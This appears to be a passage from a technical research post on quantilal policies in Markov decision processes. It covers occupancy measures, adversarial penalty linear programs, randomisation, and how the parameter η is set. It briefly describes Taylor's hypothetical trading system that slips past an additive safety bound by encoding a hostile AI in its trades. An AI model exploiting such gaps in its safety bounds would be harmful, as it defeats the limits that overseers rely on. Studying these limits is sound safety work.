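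The separate approach earns more, but its safety depends on the form of the hidden cost. If the cost arises only when both numbers are above 0.875, σ incurs it once in 64 times and the separate quantilizers incur it every time, so their expected cost is 64 times that of σ, compared with 8 times for the quantilizer over pairs. If instead the cost is the sum of one cost for each number, the separate quantilizers incur at most 8 times σ's expected cost on each number, and therefore at most 8 times in total. Assuming an additive cost thus lets the agent earn 1.875 instead of 1.67 under the same limit on cost.

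Kosoy's setting extends this from independent games to processes in which each choice affects the next situation. There too, the additive assumption never weakens the agent's guarantee. To draw a state from Z_π, one can draw a whole history under π and a step number according to the discount weights, then take the state at that step. The same procedure turns histories under σ into states drawn from Z_σ. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that applying the same procedure to two distributions never increases any Rényi divergence between them. The maximum ratio over states is therefore never larger than the maximum ratio over histories.

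### Harms that depend on the history

Under the assumption, the guarantee no longer covers harms that arise from a combination of events. In the game with ten rounds, suppose that a loss of 1,024 occurs only if the agent takes A all ten times. The reference policy does this once in 1,024 runs, so it loses 1 on average. According to the additive bound, a policy that always takes A would lose at most 2, but it actually loses 1,024.

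In a more elaborate example from Taylor, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and a human baseline would do either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million entries it runs the file as a program. By choosing when to buy and when to sell, the system could write the source code of a hostile AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the baseline, so on the additive assumption the system is at most twice as harmful as the baseline. Taylor didn't expect independent quantilizers to do this, since they would have no reason to coordinate their trades. But the additive bound doesn't rule it out, and Taylor left open whether an intermediate condition could exclude such cases while still allowing independent quantilization.

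A designer can choose intermediate conditions in an MDP by changing what the states record. If the state in the ten-round game includes the last two choices, the adversary can penalise two As in a row, and always taking A has a maximum ratio of 4. With the last k choices the ratio is 2^k, and with all ten it is again 1,024. Recording all ten extends the guarantee to the harm that the additive bound missed, but taking A every time then incurs a penalty of 1,024η, so the agent will usually follow a policy closer to σ.

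Adding the step number to the state has a similar effect. The circling boat is in the lagoon from step 1 onwards, and its maximum ratio is 4 when the state leaves out the step number. But the human pilot is in the lagoon at step 1 with probability only 1/8, so if the step number were included, the adversary could penalize being in the lagoon at that step alone, and the ratio would be 8. The choice of states is therefore part of the safety assumption, even when two descriptions give the agent the same options and stated rewards.

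Keeping the agent's individual decisions close to those of σ would not be enough. A policy that always takes A never makes any decision more than twice as likely as σ does, yet it reaches the state "ten As" 1,024 times as often. Laidlaw and colleagues prove more generally that almost no penalty based on the divergence between action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, whereas penalties based on occupancy can. In their experiments with simulated insulin treatment, limiting the divergence in occupancy directly controlled the distribution of glucose levels, which was the important quantity.

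### Why the answer is no longer the top fraction

If the agent could divide its time among the states freely, Proposition 1 would give quantilization over states instead of actions, with Z_σ as the reference distribution. The best division would be the top fraction of Z_σ, ranked by stated reward. But an agent in an MDP chooses only its actions, and the transitions determine which states follow, so it can't choose its occupancy directly.

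Kosoy gives the exact condition for a distribution Z over states to be attainable. It must be possible to split each state's share among the actions, into amounts φ(s,a) that are never negative and sum to Z(s), so that

Z(s′) = (1−λ)ζ₀(s′) + λ Σ_s Σ_a φ(s,a) T(s′|s,a).

This is the balance equation for occupancy, with φ(s,a) in place of Z_π(s)π(a|s). A division of time satisfies this equation if and only if some policy produces that division.

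To see how this affects the solution, suppose the boat race is changed so that the only way into the lagoon is a channel that takes one step to cross and has a stated reward of 0. The boat starts on the course, λ is 0.8 as before, and η is 0.02. The human pilot now spends 0.8 of the time on the course, 0.1 in the channel and 0.1 in the lagoon.

| State | Stated reward | Human share | Best share without dynamics | Share under the quantilal policy | Ratio to human share |
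|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Channel | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Lagoon | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| Guaranteed value | | | 0.8 | 0.612 | |

If the dynamics didn't constrain the agent, it would spend all its time in the lagoon, the top tenth of the reference distribution, and guarantee a value of 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8. But the boat must spend step 0 on the course and at least step 1 in the channel, with weights 0.2 and 0.16. That leaves at most 0.64 for the lagoon, which is 6.4 times its share of the reference distribution. The stated value is then 0.74, and the best guarantee is 0.74 − 0.02 × 6.4 = 0.612.

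The quantilal policy visits the channel 1.6 times as often as the human pilot, although the channel has the lowest reward of the three states. No quantilizer with q below 1 would do this, since it always gives the lowest-ranked option less than its reference probability. In a sequential problem, a low-reward state can be valuable because of where it leads, but the agent has to accept the low reward and the exposure to a penalty in that state.

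An ordinary optimal policy can be best from every initial state at once, but a quantilal policy need not be. The initial distribution affects the occupancies of both the agent's policy and σ, and so changes which state the adversary should penalise.

The dynamics also affect when a high reward is worth pursuing. If the boat could move freely between course and lagoon, each unit of time shifted to the lagoon would add 0.5 to the stated value. But every four units in the lagoon require at least one in the channel, which reduces the gain to 0.375 per unit. The worst-case loss is still 10η per unit, so the agent stops seeking extra lagoon time once η exceeds 0.0375, rather than 0.05 if it didn't have to use the channel.

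## Which policies are needed and how to compute one

Ordinary optimisation software can find a quantilal policy, even though the definition ranges over infinitely many policies with unlimited memory. This is possible because a policy's guaranteed value depends only on its occupancy, which reduces the search to a simpler problem.

### An example with three actions

An agent starts in a state with reward 0 and makes one choice. Action a leads to state A, action b leads to B, and action c leads to B or C with equal probability. The agent then stays in that state forever. The rewards of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 11. In this example, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. The reference policy σ plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

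Step 0 has weight 0.5, so every policy spends half its time in the start state. The reference policy spends 0.4 of its time in A, 0.075 in B and 0.025 in C. The table gives each policy's share of time in A, B and C divided by the reference policy's share. The ratio for the start state is always 1.

| Policy | Stated value | Ratio in A | Ratio in B | Ratio in C | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
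| Reference policy σ | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Always a | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always b | 1.5 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always c | 3.5 | 0 | 3.33 | 10 | 0.5 |
| b and c equally | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The last policy is quantilal. It guarantees twice as much as always playing c, the best deterministic policy, even though half of its choices are b, and always playing b has the worst guarantee in the table. An agent that always plays c is much more exposed in C than in B. Choosing b more often lowers the stated reward but moves time from C to B, until the two states are equally exposed.

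### Why a best policy exists

Although there are infinitely many policies, at least one achieves QV rather than only coming close to it. To show this, take a sequence of policies whose guaranteed values approach QV. Each policy is a list of action probabilities, with one entry for every possible history. We can pick a subsequence in which the probabilities for the first history converge, then a further subsequence in which those for the second history also converge, and so on down the list. The limits of these probabilities define a new policy.

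The occupancy of the new policy is the limit of the occupancies in the sequence, because the first N steps involve only finitely many histories and all later steps together have weight λ^N, which tends to 0 as N grows. Against any allowed penalty function, each policy in the sequence gets at least its own guaranteed value, so the new policy gets at least QV. The new policy therefore guarantees QV and is quantilal.

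### Why the agent can forget the past

The policy found this way may depend on the whole history, but the agent can replace it with a Markov policy. At each step n and state s, the Markov policy chooses each action with the average probability that the original policy gives it over all histories that reach s at step n, weighting each history by its probability.

Both policies have the same distribution over states at step 0. If they have the same distribution at step n, they also choose each action in each state with the same average probability, so they have the same distribution at step n+1. Their occupancies are therefore equal, and so are their guaranteed values. This holds for any weighting of the steps, but it requires penalties to depend only on the current state. If a harm depended on the order of events, the two policies could cause different amounts of it.

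Under geometric discounting, the agent doesn't need to know the step number either. Average again, this time over the steps, giving each step its discount weight times the probability of being in s at that step. If φ(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the original policy spends in s taking action a, the stationary policy is

π(a|s) = φ(s,a) / Σ_b φ(s,b).

In the two-state boat race from the first section, with λ = 0.8, suppose that a pilot races at step 0, turns into the lagoon at step 1 and circles for ever. Steps 0 and 1 have weights 0.2 and 0.16, so the boat spends 0.36 of the time on the course. On 0.16 of that 0.36 the pilot turns in, so the stationary version turns in with probability 0.16/0.36 = 4/9 whenever it is on the course. If y is its share on the course, the balance equation is

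y = 0.2 + 0.8 × (5/9) × y,

which gives y = 0.36, as before.

The balance equation needs geometric weights because it relies on each step counting λ times as much as the previous one. If only the first ten steps counted, for example, an agent might head for a distant reward early in the run but not near the end. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the same averaging proof for constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the averages of others above fixed limits.

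Policies with equal occupancy can still behave differently in individual runs. The original pilot always enters the lagoon at the same time, while the stationary version enters immediately in some runs and much later in others. A designer who cares about the worst single run as well as the average can't treat the two as interchangeable.

### Why randomisation can be necessary

An ordinary MDP never requires randomisation, because its value is linear in the occupancy. The guaranteed value is the lowest of several linear functions, one for each state on which the adversary could spend its whole budget. It can therefore be highest in the middle of the attainable set, where two of the functions cross. In the example, the lines for penalties on B and C cross where the agent plays b and c equally. If the agent plays c 60 per cent of the time, the penalty on C becomes the worst case and the guarantee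 falls to 0.9. At 40 per cent, the worst case is the penalty on B and the guarantee is 0.7.

The agent can randomise once, by drawing a deterministic policy at the start and following it throughout. This works because any occupancy that a randomised policy achieves is an average of the occupancies of deterministic policies. In the example, the agent tosses a coin between b and c. The draw has to stay hidden from the adversary, who could otherwise put the whole budget where it most harms the chosen policy.

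Some designers will still want a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation, for instance in autonomous driving. But requiring a deterministic policy may make the computation harder. The post proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints of a constrained MDP is NP-hard, so a fast general method for this would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

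The proof uses a traveller on a map of N towns who gets a reward of 1 on each departure from home. A deterministic traveller can earn exactly as much as leaving home once every N steps would give only by visiting every other town once before returning. Finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. Kosoy's game has a narrower kind of constraint, so the proof does not show how hard it is to find the best deterministic policy in that game. The method below for finding a quantilal policy is fast because it allows randomisation.

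### Why the starting point matters

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses two states, left and right, to show that a constraint can make the best policy depend on the starting distribution. Moving from left to right gives 1 under the main reward but −1 under a second reward, whose average must not be negative. Staying on the left gives 0 under both, and staying on the right gives 1 under both. Suppose that only step 0 counts and the agent starts on the left with probability β > 1/2. The best policy then stays there with probability (2β−1)/β, which is 2/3 for β = 0.75 and 1 for β = 1. The second reward from runs that start on the right offsets the −1 from some of the moves from the left, but when β = 1 there are no such runs.

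Similarly, the adversary's budget can make the agent's best choice in the start state depend on runs that never pass through it. Suppose that in the three-action example, half of all runs begin in C instead of the start state. The reference policy now spends 0.5125 of its time in C, so a large penalty there would use up too much of the budget. Always playing c raises the agent's share of C only to 0.625, about 1.22 times the reference policy's share. The largest ratio is now 3.33, in B, so always playing c guarantees 7.25 − 0.3 × 3.33 = 6.25. Playing b and c equally guarantees only 5.25, so the agent should act differently in the start state than it would if every run began there.

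The usual way of solving an MDP, which computes each state's best value from the values of the states that can follow it, fails in Kosoy's game. The adversary has one budget for all states, so the best action in one state also depends on how much time the agent spends in unrelated states. Robust Bellman equations extend the usual method to adversaries that act independently in each state, so they do not apply either.

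### The adversary's linear program

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of some unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. One such program finds QV from the adversary's side. Its unknowns are a penalty P(s) and a number V(s) for each state:

minimise Σ_s ζ₀(s) V(s)

subject to

- V(s) ≥ (1−λ)[R(s) − ηP(s)] + λ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and action a
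- P(s) ≥ 0 for every state s
- Σ_s Z_σ(s) P(s) ≤ 1.

The first line requires V(s) to be at least the value of taking any action now and then receiving V at the next state. V(s) is therefore at least the highest value the agent can achieve from s given the penalties. Minimising over V lowers its average over starting states to the average of that highest value, and minimising over the penalties makes this average as low as possible. The result is the lowest value to which the adversary can hold the agent, which equals QV by the minimax theorem.

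In the example, the solution has P(B) = 10/3, P(C) = 30 and no other penalties. Under σ, these penalties use 0.075 × 10/3 = 0.25 and 0.025 × 30 = 0.75 of the budget, for a total of 1. Multiplied by η, the penalties reduce the reward of B by 1 and the reward of C by 9, so both states are worth 2. State A is still worth 1. The start state has reward 0 and weight 0.5, so its value is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and no policy can do better against these penalties.

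### The agent's linear program

The adversary's program gives the value of the game and a worst penalty function, but not a quantilal policy. Subtracting the penalties from the stated reward and solving the resulting ordinary MDP may not give one either. In the example, actions b and c are then both worth exactly 1, so an ordinary solver might return "always b", which guarantees only −0.5.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this mistake to one in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy, including always playing rock, breaks even on average. But a player who always plays rock will lose as soon as the opponent adapts. The agent needs a policy that does well against the worst penalties and still does well if the adversary chooses again.

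The exact method from Kosoy searches for the agent's occupancy directly. Its unknowns are QV and the shares φ(s,a) of time spent in state s taking action a:

maximise QV

subject to

- φ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a
- Σ_s Σ_a φ(s,a) = 1
- Σ_a φ(s′,a) = (1−λ)ζ₀(s′) + λ Σ_s Σ_a φ(s,a) T(s′|s,a) for every state s′
- φ(s,a) = 0 for every action a in every state s that σ never visits
- QV ≤ Σ_s′ R(s′) Σ_a φ(s′,a) − (η/Z_σ(s)) Σ_a φ(s,a) for every state s that σ visits.

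The first three lines require φ to be the division of time of some policy. The second is redundant because adding up the balance equations already makes the total 1. The fourth line keeps the agent out of states where the adversary could impose a penalty without using any of its budget.

Since Σ_a φ(s,a) is Z_π(s), the last line requires QV to be at most the expected stated reward minus ηZ_π(s)/Z_σ(s), which is what the agent gets if the adversary uses the whole budget on s. There is one such inequality for each state that σ visits, so the largest QV that satisfies them all is the expected stated reward minus η times the maximum of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s). By Proposition 1, this is the guaranteed value. The maximum is not a linear function of the unknowns, so the program uses a separate linear inequality for each state instead.

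The program always has a solution, because σ's division of time satisfies the constraints. Dividing each φ(s,a) in the solution by the total for its state gives a policy, as in the formula for the stationary policy above. The agent never reaches states with a total of zero, so the policy can choose any action there.

### Solving the example

Write x_a, x_b and x_c for the shares of time spent in the start state taking each action. They sum to 0.5. The balance equations make the shares of A, B and C equal to x_a, x_b + x_c/2 and x_c/2, so the expected stated reward is x_a + 3x_b + 7x_c. The four inequalities for QV become:

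| Penalised state | Upper limit on QV |
|---|---|
| Start | x_a + 3x_b + 7x_c − 0.3 |
| A | 0.25x_a + 3x_b + 7x_c |
| B | x_a − x_b + 5x_c |
| C | x_a + 3x_b + x_c |

With x_a = 0 and x_b = x_c = 0.25, the limits are 2.2, 2.5, 1 and 1, so QV can be 1. Dividing x_b and x_c by the start state's total of 0.5 gives b and c a probability of 1/2 each.

A weighted average of the limits for B and C shows that nothing does better. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the average is x_a + 2x_b + 2x_c, and QV can't exceed it. The three unknowns sum to 0.5, so the average is at most 1. The weights are the fractions of the budget that the adversary spends on B and C. By linear programming duality, each program's solution proves that the other's is optimal, so anyone who has both can check them without repeating the search.

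*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a bound on how much an agent might need to randomise. It proves that if any policy satisfies a problem's M constraints, the problem has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. Once we fix the best maximum ratio t, the quantilal problem is of this kind, with one constraint, Z_π(s) ≤ tZ_σ(s), for each state s that σ visits.

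Counting the equations that hold at a corner of the agent's program gives a tighter limit. If k states tie for the largest ratio there, the policy uses at most k − 1 extra actions. In the example, B and C tie, so one extra action is enough.

This also means that a quantilal policy can be simpler than the reference policy even when the two have the same occupancies. In the boat race with η = 0.2, the human pilot's policy is quantilal and randomises both on the course and in the lagoon. A boat that turns into the lagoon with probability 1/16 and never leaves also spends a fifth of its time there, so it has the same guarantee.

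### Building up the solution from best responses

Fifteen years before Kosoy's work, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that must reach a goal while an opponent watches with hidden sensors. The opponent chooses from a finite list of cost functions, one for each sensor placement. Their pair of linear programs has the same structure as the two above. Kosoy's adversary fits their setting once states that σ never visits are removed, because it then needs only one penalty function for each remaining state, which uses the whole budget on that state.

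Their method uses the fact that an MDP with fixed costs is easy to solve. It keeps a short list of deterministic policies and finds the adversary's best mix of costs against them. Then it finds the agent's best deterministic policy against that mix. If that policy is already on the list, the method stops. Otherwise, it adds the policy and repeats both steps.

For the three-action example, start with the adversary's whole budget on the start state. Every policy loses 0.3 there, so the agent's best response is c. Against c, the adversary moves the whole budget to C, which lowers that state's reward from 11 to −1. The best response is now b. With b and c on the list, the remaining game is small:

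| | Budget on B | Budget on C |
|---|---|---|
| Always b | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always c | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The agent's best mix is half and half, which gives 1 in either column. The adversary's best mix puts a quarter of the budget on B and the rest on C. No other policy does better than b or c against this mix, so the method stops.

McMahan and colleagues tested their algorithms on robot-planning problems and found them at least ten times faster than solving the full linear program. Each round also gives upper and lower bounds on the value of the game, so a user can stop early and know how far the current answer might be from the best one.

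All of this assumes that the agent never observes the hidden penalties. If it could, it might want to test a state before deciding whether to stay, and its policy would have to depend on what it had learned. McMahan and colleagues point out that the problem then becomes a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve. Assuming that the agent learns nothing about the penalties makes it more cautious than it might need to be, but keeps the calculation short.

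When a learning method adjusts the policy and the penalties together, their relative speeds matter. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent must take the first action at least half the time, but otherwise as rarely as possible. When the penalty for breaking the constraint adjusted faster than the policy, the policy settled on taking the first action half the time. When the policy adjusted faster, it kept swinging between the two extremes. According to the post, almost all papers on learning in constrained MDPs that use two speeds make the policy the faster one. The penalties for a quantilal policy play the same role as the penalty in the simulation, so they should adjust faster than the policy.

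### How long the computation takes

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10^1000 deterministic policies, far too many to list, but the agent's linear program has only 10,001 unknowns and about 2,000 constraints, not counting the requirement that no share is negative. If all the inputs are rational, an algorithm can solve the program exactly in time polynomial in the length of the input, so there is always a quantilal policy with rational probabilities. When σ is stationary and its probabilities are rational, solving its balance equations also gives Z_σ in polynomial time.

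Kosoy had earlier proved a slightly weaker result, an algorithm that comes within any chosen error ε of a quantilal policy. It used the adversary's program repeatedly, forcing the agent to take one action in one state with some minimum probability and checking whether QV fell. It repeatedly halved the range of possible minimums to find a policy that loses almost nothing. Each halving doubles the accuracy, so the running time grows only with ln(1/ε). The newer method solves one linear program and is exact.

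Since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, mathematicians have known how to solve linear programs in "weakly" polynomial time, where the number of arithmetic steps may grow with the number of digits in the input, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps does not depend on the digits. Kalai (2026) also reports the discovery in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The number of arithmetic steps needed to find a quantilal policy now has a limit that depends only on the numbers of states and actions. This matters because quantilal problems can easily contain numbers with many digits, for instance when σ visits a dangerous state once in a billion steps.

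Even a polynomial algorithm can be impractical if there are too many states. To cover harms that depend on the last k choices, a designer may add those choices to the state, which can multiply the number of states by 2^k if each choice has two options. With k = 20, 1,000 states would become about a billion, and the algorithm would have to work through all of them.

### What happens as λ approaches 1

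As λ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to the distant future. We can use the adversary's program to find how QV behaves in this limit. The program's minimum lies at a corner, where enough of the inequalities hold as equations to determine all the unknowns. Solving those equations gives QV as a ratio of two polynomials in the inputs (λ, η, the rewards, the transition and starting probabilities, and the shares Z_σ). There are finitely many ways to choose the equations, so QV is made up of finitely many of these ratios, and it is continuous where they meet.

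In the boat race with η = 0.2, a single rational function covers every λ. The human pilot's lagoon share is λ/(8 − 5λ), copying the pilot remains quantilal, and QV = 0.3 + λ/(16 − 10λ). It is 0.4 at λ = 0.8 and rises towards about 0.467. The three-action example with η = 0.3 has three pieces:

| λ | Quantilal policy | Maximum ratio | QV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Copy σ | 1 | 1.8λ − 0.3 |
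| 0.375 to 0.75 | b and c equally | 5 | 5λ − 1.5 |
| Above 0.75 | Always c | 10 | 7λ − 3 |

The ratios in A, B and C do not depend on λ here, so the worst-case loss of any policy doesn't either. But with a larger λ, the agent spends less of its discounted time in the start state, where it earns nothing, and the extra stated reward from c counts for more. When λ is above 0.75, this extra reward outweighs the larger loss, and QV approaches 4.

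If σ is stationary, QV has a finite limit as λ approaches 1. The shares Z_σ are then rational functions of λ, so QV depends on λ alone once the other inputs are fixed. Two different rational functions can agree at only finitely many points, so QV can switch between them only finitely often, and a single function must apply from some value of λ up to 1. That function stays bounded because QV lies between the smallest reward minus η and the largest reward, so it has a finite limit.

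Without the condition on σ, QV may keep rising and falling as λ approaches 1. This could happen with a pilot who alternates between the course and the lagoon in spells that double in length each time, because the pilot's lagoon share keeps rising and falling too.

The quantilal policy may keep changing as λ approaches 1, even when QV converges. It may have to balance its ratios across several states, and the probabilities that achieve this can depend on λ. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, has a single deterministic policy that is optimal for every λ close enough to 1, so a designer who wants a patient agent need not choose λ exactly.

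## What the parameter η does

The linear programs take η as an input that someone has to choose, and its value determines how far the agent departs from the reference policy σ. In the three-action example from the previous section, η was 0.3 and the agent played b and c with equal probability. It would always play c if η were 0.1 and copy σ if η were 0.5.

### A budget and a price

In Kosoy's definition, the agent receives R − ηP, and the expectation of P under σ is at most 1. Write L(s) = ηP(s) for the amount that the adversary actually takes off the reward of state s. The conditions on P then become

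L(s) ≥ 0 and Σ_s Z_σ(s) L(s) ≤ η.

The agent receives R − L, so η now appears only as the adversary's budget, the largest average loss it may inflict on σ. By Proposition 1, the worst-case loss for a policy with maximum ratio t is ηt.

For the agent, the same product is a penalty of η per unit of t, as in the penalty version for single choices. Doubling the adversary's budget is therefore the same as doubling this penalty. The budget is more useful for estimating η, because it describes how wrong the stated reward is where σ goes. The penalty makes it easier to predict what the agent will do.

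### The shape of the quantilum value

If everything except η stays fixed, a policy's guaranteed value, which is its stated reward minus ηt, is a straight line in η with slope −t. The quantilum value QV is the highest value among these lines at each η. A maximum of straight lines is convex, so QV falls steeply at first and then more gently. It never stops falling, because t is always at least 1.

There are infinitely many policies, so the curve could still be smooth. A small change to Kosoy's linear program shows that it has only finitely many straight pieces. Treat t as another unknown, next to the shares φ(s,a), and maximise

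Σ_s R(s) Σ_a φ(s,a) − ηt

subject to the balance equations, φ(s,a) ≥ 0, and Σ_a φ(s,a) ≤ t Z_σ(s) for every state. The last condition also keeps the agent out of states that σ never visits. None of the conditions contains η, so the set of allowed solutions is the same for every η. It has finitely many corners, and the maximum is always at one of them. Each corner contributes one line, and where two lines cross, both policies are quantilal, as is any random choice between them.

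The straight lines, convexity and thresholds below follow from Kosoy's formulas, but Kosoy states only the more general result that QV is made up of rational functions of the inputs.

A larger η never makes the agent bolder. Suppose that one policy, with stated reward r₁ and maximum ratio t₁, is quantilal at η₁, and another, with r₂ and t₂, is quantilal at a larger η₂. Then

r₁ − η₁t₁ ≥ r₂ − η₁t₂ and r₂ − η₂t₂ ≥ r₁ − η₂t₁.

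Adding the two inequalities gives (η₂ − η₁)(t₁ − t₂) ≥ 0, so t₂ ≤ t₁. The first inequality then gives r₂ ≤ r₁.

### Very small and very large settings

As η approaches 0, the penalty for departing from σ disappears, but the agent still cannot visit states that σ never visits. It chooses a policy with the highest stated reward possible under that restriction, and if several tie, it chooses one with the smallest maximum ratio. Because QV has finitely many pieces, the agent already chooses this policy at some positive η, and lowering η further does not change its choice.

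Setting η to exactly 0 differs from letting it approach 0. Suppose the three-action example had a fourth action, which σ never takes, leading to a new state with reward 100. The agent would avoid that state for every positive η, and QV would approach 3.5 as η approaches 0. At η = 0 the penalties vanish, and an ordinary optimal policy would take the fourth action for a stated reward of 50. Kosoy's definition excludes this case by requiring η to be positive.

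At the other end, σ's own occupancy is the only one with a maximum ratio of 1. Every other corner has a larger ratio, and there are finitely many corners, so above some finite threshold the agent does best by matching σ's occupancy. A simple upper limit on this threshold needs no linear program. Let R_min be the lowest stated reward among the states that σ visits. For a policy with maximum ratio t, Z_π(s) − Z_σ(s) is at most (t−1)Z_σ(s). Multiplying by R(s) − R_min, which is never negative in those states, and adding up gives

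stated value of π − stated value of σ ≤ (t−1) × (stated value of σ − R_min).

Departing from σ adds η(t−1) to the worst-case loss. It therefore can't pay once η exceeds σ's stated value minus R_min.

In the trading example from the second section, this limit is 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, the value at which the agent began to copy the traders. In the three-action example, the limit is 0.9, but the true threshold is 0.4. The start state has the lowest reward in that example, and every policy spends half its time there, so the agent can't gain by moving time out of it.

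In the boat race with the channel, the reason the limit is 0.5 is less obvious. Above η = 0.0375, long stays in the lagoon are no longer worthwhile. But the human pilot spends as much time in the channel, which gives no reward, as in the lagoon. Until η reaches 0.5, the quantilal policy improves on this by crossing less often and staying in the lagoon once it gets there. It spends about 1.08 times as much of its time as the pilot does on the course and in the lagoon, and its share of time in the channel is 0.027 instead of 0.1. So even a fairly large η can allow small improvements that make no state much more common than it was under the pilot.

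### A sweep through the three-action example

In the three-action example, σ plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the formula for QV has three pieces:

- Below η = 0.2, the agent always plays c, and QV = 3.5 − 10η.
- From 0.2 to 0.4, it plays b and c equally, and QV = 2.5 − 5η.
- Above 0.4, it matches σ, and QV = 0.9 − η.

| η | Quantilal policy | t | Stated reward | Guaranteed value |
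|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always c | 10 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | Always c | 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | Either neighbour, or any mix of them | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | b and c equally | 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | Either neighbour, or any mix of them | 1 to 5 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Match σ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Match σ | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The policy changes abruptly at the thresholds, while QV changes continuously. Between η = 0.19 and η = 0.21, QV falls from 1.6 to 1.45, while the agent goes from playing c every time to playing it half the time. A designer who looks only at the guaranteed value could easily miss the change in policy.

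Because the curve is convex, a few runs of the linear program are enough to find all of it. Solving at η = 0.1 and η = 0.5 gives the lines 3.5 − 10η and 0.9 − η, which cross at about η = 0.289, at a height of 0.61. Solving at 0.289 gives a QV of 1.06, which is above the crossing, so there must be another line between the two. That solution's line is 2.5 − 5η, which crosses the other two at η = 0.2 and η = 0.4. Solving at those points gives exactly the heights of the crossings, so no line is missing. The whole curve takes five runs, and a designer can inspect the resulting policies before choosing η.

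### Capping the ratio instead of pricing it

A designer could also fix a limit on t and maximise the stated reward within it. This is almost equivalent to penalising t at rate η, both for single choices and in an MDP. In the three-action example, the highest stated reward with maximum ratio at most t is 0.5 + 0.4t for t between 1 and 5, then 1.5 + 0.2t up to t = 10. The slopes, 0.4 and 0.2, are the thresholds for η.

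| Cap on t | Probabilities of a, b, c | Stated reward | Values of η that give the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 and above |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 only, as a tie |
| 5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 7.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.2 only, as a tie |
| 10 or more | 0, 0, 1 | 3.5 | 0.2 and below |

With a cap of 3, the agent makes both B and C three times as common as they are under σ. No value of η makes this policy the unique best choice. At η = 0.4 it guarantees 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5, the same as following σ or playing b and c equally, so a solver could return any of the three. At any other η, one of those other two policies is better. The agent can still produce the capped policy by mixing those two, tossing a coin at the start of the run and following σ on heads or playing b and c equally on tails.

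*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example of the same problem. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Taking each available move half the time achieves this. If the two requirements are replaced with fixed rewards for time in each region, and each step at the base earns a reward of 1, this correct policy is optimal only if each step in either region also earns 1. But then the reward is the same everywhere, so a policy that never leaves the first region is also optimal. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the rewards while the agent runs, raising the reward for whichever region it visits too little.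 The agent never settles on a correct policy, but its long-run averages meet both requirements.

*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixed penalty weights can replace constraints. It notes an exception for limits close to the highest or lowest possible value. Caps of 1 and 10 fall under this exception, since each results from a range of η values.

Replacing the constraints with fixed penalties turns a constrained MDP into an ordinary one, and solving that may miss a policy that has to randomise, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) points out. Penalising the maximum ratio avoids part of this problem, because a fixed penalty on it can still make randomisation strictly better, as it does for penalties between 0.2 and 0.4. It fails only for caps that fall between two corners.

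A designer can also start from an acceptable total loss. For single choices, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes setting the quantilizer's fraction q to the expected error under the trusted distribution divided by the acceptable loss. For an MDP, the corresponding cap on t is the acceptable loss divided by η. If η is 0.3 and the acceptable loss is 0.9, the cap is 3 and the agent guarantees 0.8. Without the cap, the quantilal policy would guarantee 1.0 at the same η, by risking a loss of 1.5 in return for more stated reward.

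### Estimating η

Kosoy suggests setting η to the average overstatement of the reward under σ. People who can evaluate individual states more accurately than the stated reward does could estimate this number from a sample, but not by watching σ alone. They would run σ repeatedly, stopping after each step with probability 1−λ, and record the state in which each run stops. These states follow the occupancy Z_σ. They would then judge the true reward of each state and average the overstatements, counting an understatement as 0.

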